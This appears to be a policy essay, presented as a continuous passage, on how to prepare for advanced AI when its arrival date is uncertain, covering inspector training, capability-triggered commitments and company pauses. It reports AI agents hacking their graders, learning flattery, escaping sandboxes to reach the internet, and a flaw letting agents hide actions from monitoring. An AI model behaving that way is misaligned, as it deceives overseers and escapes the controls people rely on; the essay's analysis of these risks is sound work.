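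Some of the most useful information comes from investigating rather than waiting. Astronomers had telescopes ready to point at the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is how they learned it would miss. The public learned more about the acceleration from METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data than it would have from another eleven weeks of watching new products. Paying people to find out early is itself a form of preparation, and it takes time to train the investigators and persuade companies to let them in.

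Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the use of AI in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster, and society gradually learns how dangerous it is. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as the evidence becomes reassuring. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society has more to lose from a mistake.

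If people learn about a technology's dangers mainly by using it, slow adoption would also slow that learning. That is a good reason to start with uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as drafting documents that somebody checks, before AI runs a power grid. It isn't a reason to postpone preparation, because a country can introduce AI gradually and start training its inspectors at once. If the rollout takes longer, more of the five-year programmes will finish in time.

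## Which preparations make sense before the date is known

Training AI inspectors is easy to justify starting early. It takes years, a government can shrink the programme if AI progresses less than expected, and inspectors will be useful whatever kind of AI arrives. Many other preparations lack at least one of these features, and some could do more harm than good if planners are wrong about the date or the technology.

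### Sorting preparations

A planner can ask how long a preparation takes, how easily people can undo it, and whether it would still help if future AI worked differently from today's.

People often neglect how hard a preparation is to undo. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A country that had taken his advice would probably be short of radiologists now, and training new ones takes about ten years. Fixing flaws in hospital software carries no such risk. Human criminals already exploit them, so the work is useful even if AI stops improving.

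Some preparations only create the option to act later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories say that these tools don't exist, and governments would need years to develop some of them, such as ways to verify that a rival has stopped a training run. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary could still sign, because the tools would be needed if that turned out to be wrong.

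The table gives rough judgements for six preparations.

| Preparation | Lead time | Loss if it proves unnecessary | Useful if AI works differently? | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inspectors | About five years | Small | Yes | Now |
| Fixing software in hospitals and power grids | Months to years | Almost none | Yes | Now |
| Developing ways to verify a slowdown | Years | Small | Partly, since some methods rely on counting chips | Now |
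| Studying the internal workings of today's models | Years | Research money | Perhaps not | Now, alongside other research |
| A legal limit on training computation | One to three years | Moderate, because repeal is slow | Not if ability comes from elsewhere | Only with a date for review |
| Closing the training for a profession | Almost none | Very large | It depends on the job | After machines have done the job for some time |

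Political preparations are particularly slow. In an essay on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Dario Amodei writes that the world needs to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" for risks that will compound quickly.

### Whether early work transfers

Early research is wasted if it concerns a kind of AI that nobody builds. Some research from before large language models has turned out to be very useful, though. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach machines things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network learned to give each clip a score *R* that predicted the person's choices:

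P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*R*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*R*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*R*(B)</sup>).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. The robot practised whatever raised its score and learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The formula works for anything that people can compare, so researchers could later replace the clips with paragraphs. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to make its language model GPT-3 better at following instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in much the same way. The method's flaw also carried over to language models, which learn to give the answers that raters prefer, even though raters sometimes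 prefer flattery to the truth.

Other work assumed an AI design that was never built. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers an AI that acts only after proving in a formal system that the action serves its goal. Before building a successor that reasons the same way, the AI would need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove this about itself. The AI therefore couldn't justify building a successor whose formal system was as strong as its own, and the paper looks for ways around this problem.

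Language models don't choose actions by proving theorems about them, so a solution would do little to help Anthropic decide whether Claude can be trusted to help build the next Claude. The researchers could say that they were studying an idealised case, as physicists study motion without friction. They were also right that people would one day need to know whether an AI can be trusted to build its successor, and people now need to know this about language models.

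*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, fared better because it assumed less about how the AI would work. It describes "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the software that was grading them. The paper hadn't solved the problem, but researchers already had a name for it and a decade of experiments to draw on.

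These examples suggest that early work lasts longer when it concerns a problem that most designs share, such as how to tell a machine what people want. The evidence is thin, because successes and failures are easy to pick with hindsight. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the safety research from, say, 2010 to 2017 people still use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that some work can't usefully start early. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. He compares studying the risks of losing control on those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

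This is a good argument against having spent a pause in 2023 on such experiments. It is a much weaker argument against early research in general, since the 2017 team worked with systems far weaker than those of 2023. It also leaves out what else governments could have done during a pause, such as training inspectors or fixing software, neither of which requires a model that can deceive people.

### How preparation can backfire

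Rules can outlive the technology they were written for. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. A chatbot has no single use, so after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4's training took about twice that, so the threshold suited the strongest models of 2023. But reasoning models get part of their ability from computation they do while answering, which the threshold doesn't count.

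A legislator could instead base the rule on what a model can do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no specific values. Capability thresholds would probably fit new designs better, but they are harder to enforce because abilities are harder to measure than computation, which anyone with the records can add up. Even Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat, found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

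Preparing for a distant milestone can also draw money and attention away from harm that AI is doing now. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, may have to choose between faked pornography and self-improving AI. The conflict is weaker for measures that serve both purposes, such as incident reports and outside audits. The two kinds of harm have also begun to overlap, since AI that acts against instructions is already a problem for some organisations. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

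People who warn too loudly may be ignored later. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. Toby Ord expects the damage to be worst if AI takes a long time to arrive, because by 2035 people who worry about catastrophe may have lost much of their influence. He remarks in the Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

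Amodei runs this risk himself, because in September 2026 he worried that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that seems possible by late 2027, critics will quote him, even though he wrote only that it "could" happen. A warning tied to an observable ability is safer in this respect, because a year without that ability doesn't refute it. But a minister who has heard no dates may find it easy to do nothing.

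### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against drastic preparation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so won't take drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

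Their prediction depends on separating three things that change at different speeds: AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications. A laboratory can develop a better method in months. A company then needs to turn it into a reliable product, and hospitals or banks need to change how they operate before they benefit much. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around the motors.

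Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After experiences like that, hospitals reasonably insist on long trials. Benchmark scores measure progress in methods, so they can rise quickly for years while daily life changes slowly. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

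Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures are risky when so little is known, because they would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Suppose a government lets only a few licensed companies build powerful models. If superintelligent AI is coming and is hard to control, the restriction may give people more time to prepare. If AI is a normal technology, the restriction concentrates power in those companies, leaves other people with worse tools for defending themselves, and creates a few points whose failure would affect everyone.

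They recommend reducing the uncertainty through research and reporting, and making society more resilient so that it can better withstand whatever happens. A company that makes a language model usually can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Resilience includes many such defences, as well as protection for whistleblowers and better security for vital systems.

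*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's impact will be gradual but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It judges that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers it more important to ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The reply still supports some of their policies, because it considers AI abnormal enough that it would be too dangerous for the United States to slow its own defences.

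Events since the essay appeared in 2025 have exposed a more practical gap in it. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI is still vulnerable to an agent that breaks into its computers from outside. Unlike other industries, AI companies also adopt their own models almost at once, and METR's review found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so progress in the AI industry could become very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI responded to its escaped agents with tighter networks and software patches, which are ordinary security measures.

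Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their prediction as a median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Even if they are right about the median, there may still be a substantial chance that AI advances faster or is harder to control than they expect, and preparation is largely for such cases. They distrust attempts to quantify that chance, and one of the essays listed in their *At a glance* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. That criticism of the estimates is fair, but a government that rejects restrictions because they might be unnecessary is also judging the risk to be below some level, even if it doesn't name one.

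Resilience is therefore a good place to start, because most resilience measures help on either view. They may not be enough if AI takes over AI research, since measures such as email filters won't help anyone understand a system that redesigns itself every month. The case against drastic measures also doesn't rule out ordinary regulation. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

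### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify. A simple model shows why. Suppose the chance of early arrival is *p*, and effort matters *k* times as much in that case because so few people are ready. If returns diminish in the usual logarithmic way, the best share of effort for early arrival is

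*x* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If effort matters equally whether AI arrives early or late, preparation for early arrival should get 20% of the budget. If effort matters three times as much in the early case (*k* = 3), it should get 43%. With the same *k*, someone who puts the chance of early arrival at 70% should spend 88% of the budget on that case and 12% on later dates. The value of *k* is a guess, but the model assigns the whole budget to one case only if the other is impossible or doesn't matter.

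Ord thinks governments, universities and charities do too little to prepare for machines matching human reasoning early. But he worries that people who already work full-time on making AI go well may be betting on an early date instead of hedging, leaving too few of them to found research fields, train students or rise through a government department.

Ord's main example is writing a book. He once thought it was too late to write another, because a book needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. But if there is only a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, the book's expected value falls by only 20%. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets people who work on those risks because they read it.

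A long project can also grow in ways that a short one can't. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined since. Ord chose both examples, and both are successes, so they show that a long project can succeed but don't tell us how often that happens.

If a project has value *V* when finished in time and takes *L* years, its expected value is *V* × P(*T* > *L*), where *T* is again the years until the AI arrives. Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and 20% within five, so on his figures a five-year project beats a three-year one if it is more than 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, times as valuable. If someone else gives a 60% chance within three years and 80% within five, her five-year project has to be more than 0.4/0.2, or two, times as valuable. Some projects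 could meet even this stricter test, since Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His estimate is lower than this calculation alone would suggest, partly because AI safety has fewer workers now than it will have later, so work done now counts for more.

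People who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 reject this division of effort. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues wrote in November that, if that date is right, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, they would like all companies to pause and an international agreement to follow. On this view, a book published in 2031 may come too late for its readers to affect the outcome.

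However, Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that development goes as fast as technically possible. A successful slowdown would make the later dates more likely and give five-year projects time to produce results. So even someone who thinks most people should now work on a slowdown has reason to want others to keep training inspectors, who could use the extra years.

Long projects also have to suit a world that may look very different from today's. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035, after the leading companies have changed and perhaps after China has built up its own chip industry. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before he wrote. He concludes that people planning for late arrival should put less weight on the details of today's technology and politics and spend less time following daily AI news.

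### Commitments triggered by capabilities

A planner who doesn't know the date can promise to act when AI reaches a stated ability. For example, a company might promise not to use any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has secured the model's files. The promise would take effect in 2027 if AI reached that ability then, and the company would give up very little if AI never reached it.

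*Coordinated Pausing* describes how this could work across an industry. Companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and other developers pause related work when they hear about the result. They all then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The simplest of the paper's several versions is entirely voluntary and depends on public pressure.

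Companies began publishing commitments of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies.

The commitments have two weaknesses that no choice of threshold can remove. First, the response takes time to prepare, so a company that waits for the trigger before designing its security will be late. Second, a company that stops alone may fall behind. This second weakness led Anthropic to change its policy in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

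*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a forum post that imagines such a pause, explains what remains of the pledge. If Anthropic is two months ahead and can't show that a catastrophic risk is contained, the policy requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can, or until its lead runs out. The pledge therefore requires a delay no longer than the lead, and none from a company in second place. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that drops out may leave AI development to careless ones. But every company can reason this way, so a promise with this condition is least useful when the race is close.

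OpenAI's longest-lasting decision of the autumn was to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

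The training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training on 1 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

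So a leading company will sometimes pause. But an escape triggered this pause, and a company can't count on its first serious incident being mild. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

#### Amodei's proposals and what followed

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. He stressed that this did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the same Saturday.

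In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would require companies to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. The company considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also sees reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

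Amodei's most specific proposal is to slow down the use of AI to build its own successor. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a 14-day wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The wait would slow progress less than its length suggests, because the company can carry on with its older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

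*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress at the new speed. With *s* = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs about two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. With *s* = 2, they cost 7 and 45. The limit therefore does little while AI helps only modestly and becomes much stricter as the feedback grows, without anyone having to predict when that will happen. At 14 days, its main benefit is probably the chance to test a model before relying on it.

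Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. The forum post included a guess that a pause might cost Anthropic $2 billion of its value per day, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else or may expect a short delay to do no harm.

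Fear of losing the lead to China may be an exaggerated reason for the US not to slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and published methods, so a slower US would give them less to copy. The article predicts that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and nobody has tested them on a real slowdown.

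Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards still woefully inadequate, and objects that the company's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, it also speeds up the whole field.

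No stated threshold triggered Anthropic's November delay. Amodei says no incident did either, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay is therefore a better sign of caution than a pause after an escape would be, but a poor test of whether a company will keep a promise it made in advance. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents all the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and thinks self-regulation isn't enough. In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safety work has progressed far enough to start training. If it defined "far enough" beforehand, its evaluators could check whether it kept its word.
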